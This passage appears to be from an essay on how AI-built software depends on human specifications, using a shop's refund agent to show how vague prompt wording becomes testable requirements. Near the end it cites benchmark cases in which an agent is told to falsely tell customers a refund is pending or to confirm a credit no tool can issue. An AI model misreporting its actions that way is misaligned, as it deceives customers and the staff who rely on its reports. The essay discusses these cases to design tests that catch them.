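Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that the better AI becomes at producing software, the more the result depends on good specifications written by people. AI saves much of the effort of coding, but somebody still has to understand the problem. A programmer who notices a contradiction in the requirements can ask about it, whereas an AI system may code one interpretation without asking, then produce tests and documentation based on the same mistake. Sirqueira and Faciroli use "specification overfitting" for software that meets its specification but doesn't solve the problem, and "specification debt" for accumulated gaps and contradictions that make later changes harder.

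The claim is that specifications matter and that they matter more as AI improves. The evidence cited mostly concerns the first part. An experiment on legal compliance gave models either an isolated sentence or the whole paragraph around it. With the full paragraph, accuracy rose from 41% to 81% for GPT-4, from 33% to 69% for Mixtral and from 30% to 63% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, gained the most in percentage points but the least in proportion to its starting accuracy, so this small comparison does not settle whether better models depend more on context.

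Other results are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3, which suggests that better models need fewer requirements spelled out. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two GPT models ranked first and second out of five with complete instructions, but fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. This result fits the paradox better, although the rankings also depended on the harness.

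People don't always have to write the requirements themselves, because some rules are already documented. In one of the tests by Devanathan and colleagues, the builder using Opus 5.5 extracted an airline's current rules from more than 10,000 documents and did better than the other builders. But a model can't extract rules that nobody recorded. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, which can leave a request with several reasonable readings however capable the assistant is. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that the performance lost to incomplete prompts is hard to recover without the user's knowledge.

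A more defensible version of the paradox is that better models reduce the need to state common knowledge, but not the need to state what only the organisation knows. Mistakes also become more serious as agents gain more powers. A clerk loses a minute to a wrong guess in a draft reply, while an agent that can issue refunds may have paid out the money before anyone reads the conversation.

Sirqueira and Faciroli also warn against treating a prompt as a specification, because a specification has to stay consistent and traceable for as long as the software is in use. Many of the teams in the BARD study seem to treat prompts this way. The findings of Yang and colleagues are a good reason to keep a specification separate from the prompt, since the prompt that works best may leave out requirements that the system still has to meet.

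### "Issue refunds where appropriate"

Suppose the shop's prompt contains the instruction "issue refunds where appropriate". A model can produce sensible replies from this, but the instruction doesn't specify at least six things.

| What the prompt leaves open | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|
| Which reasons and time limits entitle a customer to a refund | The law and the shop's written policy |
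| How much the agent may pay without approval | A manager |
| What it must check first, such as earlier refunds on the order | Developers and the accounts department |
| What it may tell a customer while a refund is pending | A manager, with legal advice |
| What it should do when no rule applies | A manager |
| When the shop makes exceptions to its own policy | The staff who handle complaints |

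The gap about amounts can become this requirement:

- The agent shall not issue refunds totalling more than €100 on one order unless an employee has approved them in the order system.

Without the word "totalling", two refunds of €60 would get round the limit. A tester can try €100, €100.01 and two payments of €60. Better still, developers can build the limit into the payment tool, so that it rejects anything higher. The requirement is then as easy to check as the one about expired cards, and neither a polite customer nor a new version of the model can change the result. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that gaps in a written policy did no harm where the tools rejected invalid actions. In airline tasks, where the tools did not check eligibility, agents differed in how they applied the ambiguous rules.

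The gap about messages to customers is harder to close with code:

- The agent shall tell a customer that it has issued a refund, or that staff are considering one, only if the order system contains a matching entry. It shall break this rule in fewer than 1% of conversations about refunds.

A tester compares what the agent wrote with the order system and needs at least 299 realistic conversations without a violation. The wording will vary, so either a person or a language model whose judgements people have checked has to read the messages. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains useful test cases. In one, the user asks the agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, but no tool can issue credits. In another, the company instructs the agent to tell customers that a refund is with the finance department when the policy has already ruled it out.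 That instruction is clear but contradicts the requirement, and a team that has written both down can find the conflict before a customer does.

Only the staff can fill the gap about exceptions. Suppose the written policy allows returns within 30 days, but the clerks have always accepted Christmas presents until the end of January. They never wrote this down because everyone at the complaints desk knows it. The shop's records would show some refunds after 30 days but not the reason for them, so a developer who used those records as examples might teach the agent that the deadline does not matter.

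To find its unwritten exceptions, the shop can ask its clerks when they last gave a refund that the policy didn't allow. If their answers differ, a manager has to decide which exceptions to keep. The written policy may need correcting too. In one case in *PolicyBank* (2026), a customer whose office chair arrived broken wants the same model again, but the exchange rule can be read as allowing only a different product. Until the shop has settled its exceptions, it can require the agent to pass every late return to a clerk. This requirement is easy to check, and if the clerks record the reasons for their decisions, the shop can gradually build the list of exceptions that it couldn't write at the start.
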